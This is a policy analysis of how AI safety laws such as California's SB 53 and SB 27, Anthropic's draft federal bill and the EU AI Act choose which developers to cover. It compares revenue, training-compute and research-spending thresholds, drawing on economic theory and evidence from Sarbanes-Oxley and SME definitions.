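Economists call the practice of setting lighter rules for smaller firms regulatory tiering. William Brock and David Evans gave it its classic treatment in the mid-1980s. A simplified version of the argument needs only three quantities. Let a rule cost each firm a fixed amount $F$, plus $v$ for every dollar of sales, and let it prevent harm worth $b$ for every dollar of sales. Covering a firm with sales $s$ is worthwhile if

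$$b s > F + v s, \quad \text{or} \quad s > \frac{F}{b - v},$$

provided that $b$ is larger than $v$. If it is not, the rule costs more than it prevents at any size.

If compliance costs a firm $5 million a year plus 1 cent per dollar of sales, and prevents 3 cents of harm per dollar of sales, the benefits of covering a firm exceed the costs only when its sales are above $250 million. Covering a firm with $50 million in sales would cost $5.5 million and prevent $1.5 million of harm, so exempting it saves society $4 million a year. Covering a firm with $5 billion in sales would cost $55 million and prevent $150 million of harm.

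Bradford, a law professor, worked through a fuller model of this kind in *Does Size Matter?* (2004) and concluded that it supports small-business exemptions whatever assumptions one makes in building it. But he called the case for exemptions "more ambiguous" once he considered transaction costs, the cumulative effect of regulation and other practical matters. An exemption is worthwhile only if it saves more than it costs firms and officials to work out who qualifies.

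The argument is weakest for AI in its assumption that the harm a rule prevents grows with sales. That is reasonable for many rules, since a bakery with a tenth of the customers can poison roughly a tenth as many people. SB 53, though, is about single catastrophic incidents. If the danger depends on what the model can do and not on how much the company sells, then covering any frontier developer prevents the same harm, $H$, and the condition becomes $H > F + v s$. On that assumption there is no reason to exempt small firms in particular, which are if anything the cheapest to cover because their variable costs are lowest. Harm may still grow somewhat with sales, since a model with more users also has more people who might misuse it.

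Exemptions can also change which firms cause the harm. Kaplow, in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, notes that exempt firms may cause a disproportionate share of it, both because no rule restrains them and because customers move to them. If covered labs raise their prices to pay for safety testing, some customers will switch to a lab that does none. In Kaplow's model, unlike in the simple formula, a higher cost of regulation does not always justify a higher exemption threshold.

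### Whether regulation really costs small firms more

The broadest evidence comes from *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023), which estimates the share of each firm's wage bill spent on compliance. The paper rates how closely 19,636 work tasks described in a government database relate to regulation, then combines the ratings with data on jobs and wages at about 1.2 million American workplaces between 2002 and 2014. The average share was 1.34% on the strictest definition and 3.33% on a broad one that includes tax work.

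The share of wages spent on compliance peaked at firms with around 500 employees, where it was 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest. The published version by Trebbi and Zhang reports the same two figures. If the smallest firms spent 1 cent of each wage dollar on compliance, firms with 500 employees would spend about 1.47 cents and the largest about 1.25. The smallest firms therefore spent the smallest share, which seems to contradict the fixed-cost argument.

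Looking for the reason, Trebbi and colleagues found that large firms hired more compliance specialists, as one would expect if the work has fixed costs that a big firm can spread. The rise from small to mid-sized firms matched the way regulators shield small businesses from many requirements. They found no sign that softer enforcement played a sizeable part. The smallest firms therefore pay little because the law already exempts them, so their low costs don't indicate what they would pay under a uniform rule. When exemptions exist, the firms that pay most are those that have outgrown them but are still too small to spread the cost. Fortune (2024) describes the result as "a big hill to climb" for small businesses that want to expand.

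The estimate leaves out work that firms buy from outside lawyers and accountants. This omission matters particularly for small firms, because a company with eight staff is more likely to buy that work than to hire someone to do it. Trebbi and colleagues cite industry surveys in which outside advisers made up 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but the share could well be higher among the smallest firms.

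Chambers and McLaughlin, writing for the Mercatus Center, a research institute that generally favours less regulation, found that growth in an industry's regulation was associated with a fall of about 0.5% in its number of small firms. They found no significant link for large firms. The correlation is modest, and industries that attract more rules may be losing small firms for other reasons.

Narrower evidence comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Like the AI laws, it requires companies to assess themselves. Managers must assess their company's internal controls (the checks that keep its accounts accurate), and at larger companies an outside auditor must report on that assessment. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied the act's costs in 2006. Public companies with a market value of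 $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, Fox News reported, compared with 13 cents at companies worth more than $1 billion. The figures for sizes in between, reproduced in RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?*, fall steadily from 56 cents to 25 as companies get larger. All these figures cover the whole audit bill, including work that companies would have paid for without the act.

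In 2010, Congress permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares from the auditor's check. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) found that, in a sample of 98 companies that lost an exemption, audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change, and by another $47,000 the year after. The GAO warns that the sample does not represent all companies. For a company with $100 million in revenue, $219,000 is about 0.2% of revenue, much less than the 5% in the illustration above. But one biotechnology company told the GAO that losing its exemption would add $500,000 in audit fees and $400,000 in internal costs.

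It is less clear whether the exemption has cost investors much. From 2014 to 2016, 4.0% of "emerging growth companies", a category of exempt, newly listed firms, had to correct material errors in their accounts each year. The rate was 2.7% among mid-sized companies that had the audit, but 2.5% among other exempt firms, so the lack of an audit cannot be the whole explanation. Emerging growth companies also tend to be young, which may contribute. Whitehouse (2017) reported on a cost-benefit study suggesting that investors were no better off for the exemption. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US public companies, considered extending the exemption to companies with up to $250 million of publicly held shares. Its staff found no specific evidence that the savings would justify the lost protection, according to Claims Journal (2011).

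In 2020 the SEC widened the exemption, using a revenue test much like California's, with companies such as biotechnology firms still developing their products in mind. A company with less than $100 million in revenue no longer needs the auditor's check, but only if the public holds less than $700 million of its shares. The SEC thus accepted low revenue as a reason for relief but set a ceiling on the value of publicly held shares. SB 53 has no such ceiling, so an AI lab that investors value at $50 billion can still get the lighter duties if its revenue is low.

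### What AI safety duties might cost

The Assembly committee explained both of its revenue figures but did not estimate what the duties would cost a developer of any size. The case for the exemption therefore rests on an analogy with other kinds of regulation and on general reasoning about fixed costs.

Anthropic's letter to the committee suggests that the bill would add little cost for companies already at the frontier. It says the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other leading developers already follow, and names Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar frameworks. If so, these companies already spend most of the money that compliance would require. A newer lab without such practices would have to build them from scratch, so the rule would cost it more than it would cost an established company, even before one compares their revenues. However,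 a new lab can copy a good deal from the frameworks its rivals have published.

Sarbanes-Oxley gives a very rough idea of what complying with AI safety rules might cost. In a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti, which the GAO cites, companies with between $1 billion and $10 billion in revenue spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million a year on internal compliance. Those with more than $10 billion spent about $1.8 million, so costs rose far more slowly than revenue. Testing an AI model for dangerous abilities takes scarcer specialists than testing accounting controls, and a lot of computing time, so it could cost much more. At $1.8 million a year, compliance would cost a lab with $50 million in sales 3.6% of its revenue.

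Some duties look expensive for the benefit they provide. The Reason Foundation worries that the regular summaries of internal risk assessments required of large developers could become a formality when nothing has changed.

### Whether an exemption props up weaker firms

Richard Pierce, an American law professor, argued against special treatment for small firms in *Small Is Not Beautiful* (1998), saying that an exemption works as a subsidy. A firm that cannot afford to prevent the harm it causes passes part of its costs to other people, and the exemption lets it take business from firms that cover their own costs. *In Praise of Big Business* (2012), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, makes a related argument that policy should ignore size because large firms are more productive, pay higher wages and do more research.

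Whether Pierce's objection holds depends on the same quantity as the theory of tiering. Suppose a small lab can supply a unit of some AI service for $1.00, or for $1.10 if it must meet the safety duties, and a large rival can supply it for $1.05 with the duties included. Customers buy from the large lab under a uniform rule and from the small one under an exemption, so the exemption saves 5 cents per unit. If the small lab's lack of safety work causes more than 5 cents of expected harm per unit, the harm outweighs the saving and Pierce is right. If it causes less, the uniform rule would drive out a lab that serves customers more cheaply, even counting the harm.

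Defenders of the exemption can also argue that competition matters for more than current prices. Trebbi and colleagues note that compliance costs that fall with size can discourage new firms and concentrate an industry. In AI, concentration may be a safety problem. The committee warned that widespread use of a few models could expose hospitals and banks to the same flaw at the same time. But $500 million in revenue is a generous threshold for a newcomer, and a company that has paid for a frontier training run is hardly the kind of small business that most such exemptions are meant to protect.

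### A lighter duty in place of an exemption

Legislators can also apply a shorter version of a rule to small firms, an option missing from the simple theory, which considers only full coverage and exemption. In the earlier example, the full rule would have cost a firm with $50 million in sales $5.5 million and prevented $1.5 million of harm. Suppose that a shorter version costs $200,000 and prevents a third of that harm, or $500,000. Society is then $300,000 better off with the short version than with an exemption, and $4.3 million better off than with the full rule. Fixed costs are therefore a reason to excuse small firms from some requirements, but not necessarily from all of them.

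The September version of SB 53 moved in this direction by giving every frontier developer some duties. But its basic transparency report does not have to mention danger, so it can prevent little harm. A more useful short version of the duties might require a smaller developer to test for the one or two most serious dangers and publish a page on the results. That would cost more than the current report but much less than a full framework with yearly reviews.

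Exemptions can also be temporary. Emerging growth companies are exempt from the Sarbanes-Oxley audit for at most five years, which gives them time to build their controls. SB 53 sets no time limit, so a lab whose revenue stays low can remain in the lower tier indefinitely.

Another option is to relieve companies of the fixed cost of testing. Anthropic says that a government agency should ideally be able to test models itself, and suggests public or pooled funding for independent evaluators. Its aim is to keep evaluators independent of the companies they judge, but this would also help small developers. If the state paid for the tests, a lab with $50 million in sales would not need its own testing team, and much of the cost argument for exempting it would no longer apply.

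## The case for measuring AI development instead of the firm

Suppose two labs have each trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. One spends $3 billion a year on research and has no customers. The other spends $300 million and sells $600 million of services. California's revenue test puts the first lab in the lighter tier and the second in the heavier one. People who think these tiers should be reversed would ignore sales and staff and measure how much AI development a company does. Some would count the operations that go into each model, and others what the whole company spends on AI research in a year.

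### Why lawmakers count operations

Ideally, a law about dangerous models would apply to models with dangerous abilities. But as Belfield (2024) pointed out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, developers often find out what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. By then someone may have misused or stolen it. Developers can estimate training compute, the number of operations used in training, before they start, because they have to secure thousands of chips for months. A government can ask for that estimate.

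Training compute also helps predict how well a model will perform. Researchers have found that performance improves predictably as developers use more compute and data, a pattern known as scaling laws. Belfield put the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10²¹ operations and that of GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. Caputo (2025) explains that scaling laws let regulators roughly predict how big an advance a new model will be and concentrate on the large companies that can best bear the burden.

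Compute thresholds also seemed to make a separate test for small firms unnecessary. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that the largest models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a threshold at that level automatically exempts smaller developers. Belfield adds that anyone who can pay for such a training run can pay for compliance, which would cost a small fraction as much.

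That last argument depends heavily on where the threshold is. The table uses the earlier assumptions about chip rental and a fixed compliance cost of $5 million a year.

| Size of training run | Chip rental | $5 million as a share of the rental |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | $5.6 million | 90% |
| 10²⁶ operations | $56 million | 9% |
| 10²⁷ operations | $560 million | 0.9% |

Labs also pay for staff, data and failed experiments, so the true shares are lower. Still, Belfield had a threshold of 10²⁶ in mind and expected governments to raise it over time. A company can cross the 10²⁵ threshold used in the EU and in several recent American proposals without being rich.

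### What the count misses

Few supporters of compute thresholds think that the number of operations measures danger. LawAI, a think tank on AI law, called the thresholds an "excellent initial filter" in its comments on the draft report of California's expert working group, and recommended combining them with tests of what models can do. Under such a scheme, a developer that crosses the threshold has to run the tests, and the results decide what happens next. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error than catching a harmless one, because nobody has to test the missed model, while the harmless one only goes through some unnecessary testing.

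Critics have therefore focused on models below the threshold. Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that the thresholds were shortsighted because the link between training compute and ability was unstable. That September OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan report in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that o1-mini beat many of the largest models of the time at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

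Some AI models perform better when they have more time to think, which takes compute each time someone uses them. Laws that count training compute leave this out. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates the problem with an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers straight away. A model that samples many answers or reasons for longer might reach the same ability after 10²⁴. The EU would presume that the first model poses systemic risk, but not the second.

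Ansari also cites Pistillo and Villalobos on three other ways to get a strong model with little compute: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, and enlarging an existing model. He still considers thresholds useful for identifying models that may be highly capable, as long as other rules govern what happens after training.

Training compute still matters. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), leading models now take about 10²⁷ operations to train. That is about fifty times Belfield's figure for GPT-4, and companies would be unlikely to pay for it if small models with long thinking times did just as well. A compute threshold therefore probably still catches the most capable models. It is less reliable for models that are slightly behind the best but still capable enough to be dangerous. When Anthropic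 endorsed SB 53, it called 10²⁶ operations an acceptable starting point that might miss some powerful models.

Training compute has also become harder to count. In the first years of compute thresholds, the initial training run used roughly 99% of the total. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, observers thought that later stages such as reinforcement learning took 10 to 20%. SB 53 counts those stages, but Ball and Ramakrishnan list less clear cases, such as when developers use existing models to write training data for new ones, or when a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy.

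Suppose a lab's successful run took 8 × 10²⁵ operations, an earlier failed stretch took 1.5 × 10²⁵, and generating training data took 1 × 10²⁵. The total is 8 × 10²⁵ if neither extra counts and 10.5 × 10²⁵ if both do, so whether the model crosses California's threshold depends on what is counted. Two states with identical thresholds could also count these operations differently, so that the model is covered in one state but not the other.

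A company might use a covered model to invent a more efficient design, then train a successor that matches the first model with a tenth of the compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the successor should also be covered, and whether the answer changes if human researchers did half the work. Legislators can settle such questions by definition, but they would have to write the definitions while training methods keep changing.

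One alternative is to define covered models by their abilities. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have a federal agency write such a definition and keep it current. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law triggered by dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for them, since only developers that found them would take on new duties. The public now depends largely on developers to look for these abilities.

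### Measuring what the company spends

In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law cover large AI companies regardless of which models they have. They call this entity-based regulation. The approach only determines which companies the law covers, and those companies' duties could still include testing individual models.

Their sample clause covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. Only work on general-purpose AI counts, so a car maker that spends billions on self-driving software would not be covered. Because plans count, a lab that spent $300 million last year and has budgeted $2 billion for this one is covered from January. California does not treat a lab as large until the year after its revenue makes a similar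 jump.

The main argument for this approach is that some dangers do not come from any one model. A company might guard a valuable training method so badly that a hostile government steals it and builds its own powerful models. It might fail to vet a new employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each trained with little compute, or keep a weak model that knows how to make a pathogen alongside a strong one that can act on its own. In each case the danger depends on how the company operates, and rules that apply only to models above a compute threshold could miss it.

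Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks. American law regulates drugs one product at a time, which makes sense because a pill does not become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank's loans and deposits can become dangerous overnight if the bank is badly managed, so much of banking law depends on features of the bank, such as its size. An AI model on a company's servers is more like a deposit than a pill, because the company can change it, give it new tools or loosen its safeguards at any time. The comparison is weaker for models whose weights the developer has published, since nobody can recall or centrally manage them.

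Supporters also expect a trigger based on AI spending to last longer. The list of companies that spend billions on AI changes more slowly than training methods do, and legislators with no technical background can understand a spending threshold. If the threshold is high enough, small companies stay exempt and regulators can focus their limited time on a handful of developers.

A spending threshold also raises the problem of what to count. A lab that spends $700 million on compute and $400 million on researchers' salaries would exceed a $1 billion threshold that includes salaries, but not one that counts only compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention both as possible designs. These questions seem easier than the ones about training compute, because accountants already deal with costs and salaries, and the answers don't change with each new training method.

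California's working group raised the more serious objection, that small companies can build powerful models. Ball and Ramakrishnan treat the omission of small companies as an advantage, but whether it is one depends on how dangerous a model a lab can build for, say, $100 million. Their comparison with banks does not help answer that question.

### California's SB 27

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would put a spending test into California law. Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill on 7 December 2026. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Justice co-sponsors it. The bill defines a "very large frontier developer" as a company that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the last 12 months and has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) explains that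 the $1 billion covers both compute and staff pay. It describes no revenue condition, so a lab without customers could qualify.

The bill's main purpose is to slow AI development, and its duties are much heavier than those in SB 53. From April 2027 these developers could use only a limited share of their compute for frontier research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. They would also have to wait a set period after the last change to a model's weights before using that model to speed up their own research. The bill leaves the share and the period blank for now.

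A company-level test suits such duties. A limit on the share of compute that goes to research can only apply to a company, because a single model has no such share. A revenue test would be a poor fit, though, since a lab with no sales can advance as fast as one with many.

Compute still matters beyond the requirement of one large model, because spending counts toward the $1 billion only if it goes to models above 10²⁵ operations. A company that spends $1.5 billion on research, $600 million of it on smaller models, has $900 million that counts and falls outside the category.

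Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they consider the exemption for models below 10²⁵ its main weakness. They think training methods are probably improving so fast that a new model below that threshold can already beat the older, larger models companies could still use during the waiting period. A company could then do its research with the smaller model and avoid the wait and perhaps the limit on compute. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

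If they are right about smaller models, SB 27's compute threshold has the same problem that critics found in earlier laws. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause avoids this problem by describing the kind of AI under development instead of setting a number of operations. But a court might find the clause's reference to reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition" harder to apply than a threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

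### The dispute over Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic recommends the combined test of compute and company size in a policy framework it published in June 2026. Its staff then turned the framework into a draft federal bill for a few congressional offices. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

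The next day David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the draft on X under the heading "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as it stood it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November, EconoTimes reports, he argued that rules with such a low threshold would reach developers of less capable systems, and that rich labs could absorb the costs more easily than small ones.

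The objection is strong against a threshold of 10²⁵ operations alone. On the assumptions above, renting the chips for a training run of that size costs about $5.6 million, which many start-ups can raise. The price will also fall. If it halved every two years, for example, the same run would cost $1.4 million after four years, and the threshold would then cover companies that nobody thinks of as frontier developers.

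But the framework behind the draft has a second condition, that a developer have $500 million a year in AI revenue (a figure that rises with inflation) or $1 billion in research spending. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, describes the draft as a translation of the framework into legislative language. If the draft kept the second condition, a start-up that trains a 10²⁵-operation model for $5.6 million would have to spend about 180 times that amount on research in a year, or earn $500 million from AI, before the rules applied to it, even if chips became cheaper. If the draft dropped the condition, Sacks is right about start-ups.

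Even with both conditions in place, part of his warning still applies. More and more software companies build AI into everything they sell, and could soon count most of their revenue as AI revenue. One with $800 million in sales that trains its own modest model would come under the framework as soon as the model passed 10²⁵. In time, this could happen to many established technology companies. For them, $5 million a year would be less than 1% of revenue, but some would be far from the frontier. A spending condition without the revenue alternative would leave most of them out.

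Sacks also assumes that the threshold should follow the leading models, which use about a hundred times as much compute. In its framework, Anthropic instead bases the threshold on how much compute it might take to train a dangerous model, and warns that this amount may fall. If 10²⁵ operations are enough to train a model that can help make a biological weapon, that model is dangerous however much more compute the leading labs use. Sacks's comparison shows that models trained with 10²⁵ operations are behind the leaders, but it doesn't show whether they are safe.

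Most other critics thought the draft too weak. Hashim objected in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that evaluators would not need a licence, that the Commerce Department would have to win in court to block a dangerous model, and that the bill would override state laws such as SB 53. Cimino's statement mainly addressed such complaints, and he promised to revise the wording on state laws. On 7 December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he had not read the text and that the team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

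### Where the two measures disagree

Compute and spending tests classify the biggest labs the same way, but they differ on a lab that trains a large model on a small budget and on a rich lab that has not yet trained a large model. The table applies four tests to four hypothetical labs, none of which earns more than $500 million a year from AI.

| | Compute only, above 10²⁵ | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | SB 27 | Anthropic's framework |
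|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spends $3bn a year, largest model 10²⁷ | covered | covered | covered | covered |
| Spends $150m a year, largest model 10²⁶ | covered | no | no | no |
| Spends $2bn a year, largest model so far 5 × 10²⁴ | no | covered | no | no |
| Spends $20m a year, model of 10²⁴ that reasons at length | no | no | no | no |

The lab with $150 million is the strongest case for counting training operations. It has trained a model five times the size of GPT-4 on a budget that would be small for a large company. If that model can help someone carry out an attack, the lab's low spending does not reduce the danger and may increase it, because a small lab has fewer people to test the model and guard its weights. Under a test based only on spending, the lab could release the model without telling the government anything.

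The strongest case for measuring spending is a lab that has $2 billion but has not yet done a big training run. It may spend a year and a half on experiments first, and by then it may have methods worth stealing and hundreds of AI agents working on its research. A rule that covers models has little to apply to until that run starts. An established lab between releases is in a similar position, although California's law reduces the problem for such labs because a company that has trained one model above 10²⁶ operations remains a frontier developer afterwards.

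SB 27 and Anthropic's framework both cover only large companies with large models, so they leave out both of these labs. This is less of a drawback for SB 27, because a lab with $150 million a year is unlikely to set the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's framework is about catastrophic harm from models, including biological weapons, so leaving out the $150 million lab is harder to defend.

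## The case against relying on one measure

Revenue, training compute and research spending each leave out some developers that lawmakers might want a safety law to cover. Some critics think relying on only one measure is a bigger problem than which measure is chosen. International lenders faced similar criticism in the 2000s over their definitions of a small firm.

### One ceiling for every country

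The World Bank and similar institutions support small firms in poorer countries through loans and investment funds, so they have to decide which firms are small. In 2008 the World Bank's ceiling in every country was 300 employees and $15 million in annual sales. Gibson and van der Vaart (2008), in *Defining SMEs*, pointed out that most of Ghana's 100 largest manufacturers fell under this ceiling. So did the Ghanaian manufacturing subsidiaries of Nestlé and Unilever, which had little need for a development bank's support.

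A fund with money from the World Bank Group and the Norwegian government invested $4 million in a drug company in Tanzania that was buying a Kenyan rival. The company had fewer than 300 full-time staff and less than $15 million in sales, but it was the country's largest drug company. The same $4 million could have funded ten expanding firms at $400,000 each. Gibson and van der Vaart acknowledged that they had both run an investment fund that could be seen as a competitor.

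Their alternative ties the definition to the wealth of the country. If $y$ is national income per head, adjusted for local prices, a registered firm is an SME when its annual turnover $T$ satisfies

$$10\,y \le T \le 1000\,y.$$

Ghana's income per head was $2,370, so an SME there would have a turnover between $23,700 and $2,370,000. Thailand's was $8,440, which gives a range of $84,400 to $8,440,000. A firm with $5 million in sales would be an SME in Thailand, but in Ghana its sales would be more than twice the upper limit.

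| Country | Income per head | Lowest turnover | Highest turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania | $730 | $7,300 | $730,000 |
| Ghana | $2,370 | $23,700 | $2,370,000 |
| Thailand | $8,440 | $84,400 | $8,440,000 |
| Argentina | $15,390 | $153,900 | $15,390,000 |

The World Bank's $15 million limit was about right for Argentina and about twenty times too high for Tanzania. Gibson and van der Vaart compare two meat processors, each with $1 million in sales. The one in Haiti is probably among the largest in its country, with the contacts and privileges of an industry leader. The one in Poland is a minor firm among much bigger competitors, which is the kind of firm that small-business aid is supposed to help.

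They admitted that 10 and 1,000 might look arbitrary, but defended them by pointing to the results those numbers give. They also offered the formula as a starting point that a lender could adjust for a particular project or region.

In *A Universal Definition of Small Enterprise*, Kushnir, a World Bank Group consultant who had collected definitions from more than 120 countries, doubted that one definition could ever suit everyone. Kushnir compared a universal definition to the bed of Procrustes, the bandit in Greek myth who stretched or cut his guests to fit it. Governments had good reasons to differ, such as population size or economic structure, but also bad ones. In one case, a maker of petroleum products had to have fewer than 68 employees to qualify, while a similar maker of chemicals could have up to 100. Kushnir suspected that firms sometimes lobbied for a definition that would include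 them.

Kushnir's own suggestion was close to the formula. Every country would use the same measure but set its own threshold. The objection to the formula was that turnover figures for small firms in developing countries were extremely hard to get, while most countries had data on headcount. The formula also covers only registered firms, and in some countries unregistered firms outnumber them eight to one.

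Nyantakyi (2020), in *Enterprise Size Classification in Africa*, applied the formula to a sample of African firms, alongside the definition used by the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's arm for private business. In the sample, 57% of firms were SMEs under both definitions, so the choice between them made no difference for most firms. Firms that were SMEs only under the formula had more trouble getting finance than firms that were SMEs only under the IFC definition, but they also created fewer jobs.

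### Two complaints that are easy to confuse

Gibson and van der Vaart mainly objected to lenders using one number in very different countries. A lender can fix that by keeping turnover as the measure and changing the ceiling from country to country. Nyantakyi's results point to another problem with using one definition for different purposes. A lender that wants to reach firms the banks have turned away would do better with the formula, and one that wants to create jobs would do better with the IFC's definition. Adjusting the ceiling can't settle which definition is right, because the lenders have different goals.

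Both complaints apply to AI laws. Training compute varies enormously between kinds of model, so a threshold of 10²⁶ operations may be sensible for models that write text but useless for models trained on genetic sequences, which might be dangerous at a small fraction of that. As with Ghana and Thailand, the remedy is to set a separate threshold for each kind of model.

The comparison is limited, though, because the formula judges a firm against its surroundings in order to direct aid to firms weaker than their rivals, while a model's danger does not depend on how it compares with other models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. A model drops out of that category once better ones have been around for long enough, but it keeps its abilities, including any ability to help someone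 make a pathogen.

### Matching the measure to the purpose

The second complaint, that different purposes need different measures, recurs throughout *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), by the expert group that advised California's governor before SB 53 passed. The report sorts possible thresholds for AI developers into four kinds and pairs each with an existing American or European rule.

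| What the threshold measures | Example for AI | Example from another field |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | number of employees | US firms with at most 10 employees need not keep certain injury logs |
| The cost of building the model | computing cost of development | US plants need a permit if they can emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the industry |
| The model itself | score on a test of finding software flaws | lead in children's products may not exceed 100 parts per million |
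| The model's impact | number of commercial users | online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties |

Their main advice is to start from what the law is for. If legislators want to encourage start-ups, a limit on headcount or revenue is appropriate. If they want to stop people from using a model to write malware, they should look at how well it performs on tests of that ability. If they worry about a whole economy depending on one model, they should count its users.

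Bommasani and colleagues give the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer that ordinary measures of company size would miss. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by headcount. The same measures would cover huge companies from other industries that are only trying AI out. Bommasani and colleagues warn only against customary measures that ignore the specifics of the AI industry, so their warning does not obviously apply to a test of AI spending like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan propose.

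The objection does seem to apply to SB 53, which counts revenue from any business. But the legislature used revenue to spare smaller companies, and Bommasani and colleagues accept it for that purpose, so both supporters and critics of the law can quote them. SB 53 is also meant to prevent catastrophes, and its two purposes conflict when a company with modest sales has a very powerful model. The heavier duties apply only to companies with both high compute and high revenue, so such a company is always exempt from them.

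The group also has doubts about training compute. It writes that compute "should not be used alone" because this measure takes no account of how a company releases its model or who comes to depend on it. Among more than 60 responses to the group's draft, some called compute thresholds necessary and others wanted the group to dismiss them more firmly, but all agreed that the thresholds had serious flaws.

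Tests of the model and counts of its users fit the purposes of safety law better, but both are harder to apply. Experts do not yet agree on which tests to trust, and a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download may not know how many people use it.

### The EU's list of criteria

Two legal texts try to combine several measures, and the one in force is in the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations, but it also lets the European Commission designate a model itself. *Article 51*, in the Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the Commission to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the models the Act already treats as high-impact.

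For that decision, Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists seven criteria:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or related figures such as cost, time or energy;
- the kinds of input and output, for example text, images or biological sequences;
- results on tests of ability, including how independently the model can work and what tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it;
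- the number of registered end-users.

The list covers three of the four Californian kinds of measure. It leaves out measures of the company itself, such as a developer's revenue and headcount. It also sets no minimum score and gives the criteria no weights. Under Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, the decision should rest on an "overall assessment" of the criteria.

A lab might train a model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half of the EU's threshold, and sign up 12,000 European businesses to use it. The model used too little compute to be presumed to pose systemic risk, but its reach gives the Commission a reason to examine it. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can also prompt a designation by alerting the Commission. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

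The European Commission's *Article 52* allows a designated provider to ask the Commission to reconsider, but only after six months and with new reasons. The Commission can also change the designation criteria without asking the European Parliament for a new law.

Of the seven criteria, reach is the least like compute. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study in the Commission's research repository, proposes a way to measure it, on the grounds that some risks, such as those from a model's biases, come from wide use, whatever the model's abilities. A model that screens job applications for half the employers in Europe could do more harm of this kind than a far more capable one with a thousand users. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes two drawbacks. More providers might come under the rules, and regulators would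 need to learn how to monitor bias and misinformation as well as technical abilities.

### A California ballot proposal with six measures

California came briefly within reach of a much more elaborate test. The state lets citizens propose laws directly to voters if they collect enough signatures. Oldham (2026), in *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, drafted a proposal, numbered 25-0034A1, to regulate large AI companies through a new state commission. A company would have met its scale test if it exceeded any two of these six figures:

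| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Market valuation, if AI is a substantial part of the business | $10 billion |
| Capital raised for AI development | $1 billion |
| Yearly spending on AI research and development | $500 million |
| Yearly revenue from AI-enabled products or services | $500 million |
| Compute used to train AI systems | 10²⁶ operations |
| Employees worldwide in AI research, safety or deployment | 500 |

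British company law also uses an any-two rule, but it treats a company as small if it meets the limits on any two of three measures. Under a rule that treats a company as large if it passes the thresholds on any two of six measures, fifteen different pairs could make it large. A lab with no customers could count as large because of its valuation and the capital it had raised, neither of which matters under SB 53.

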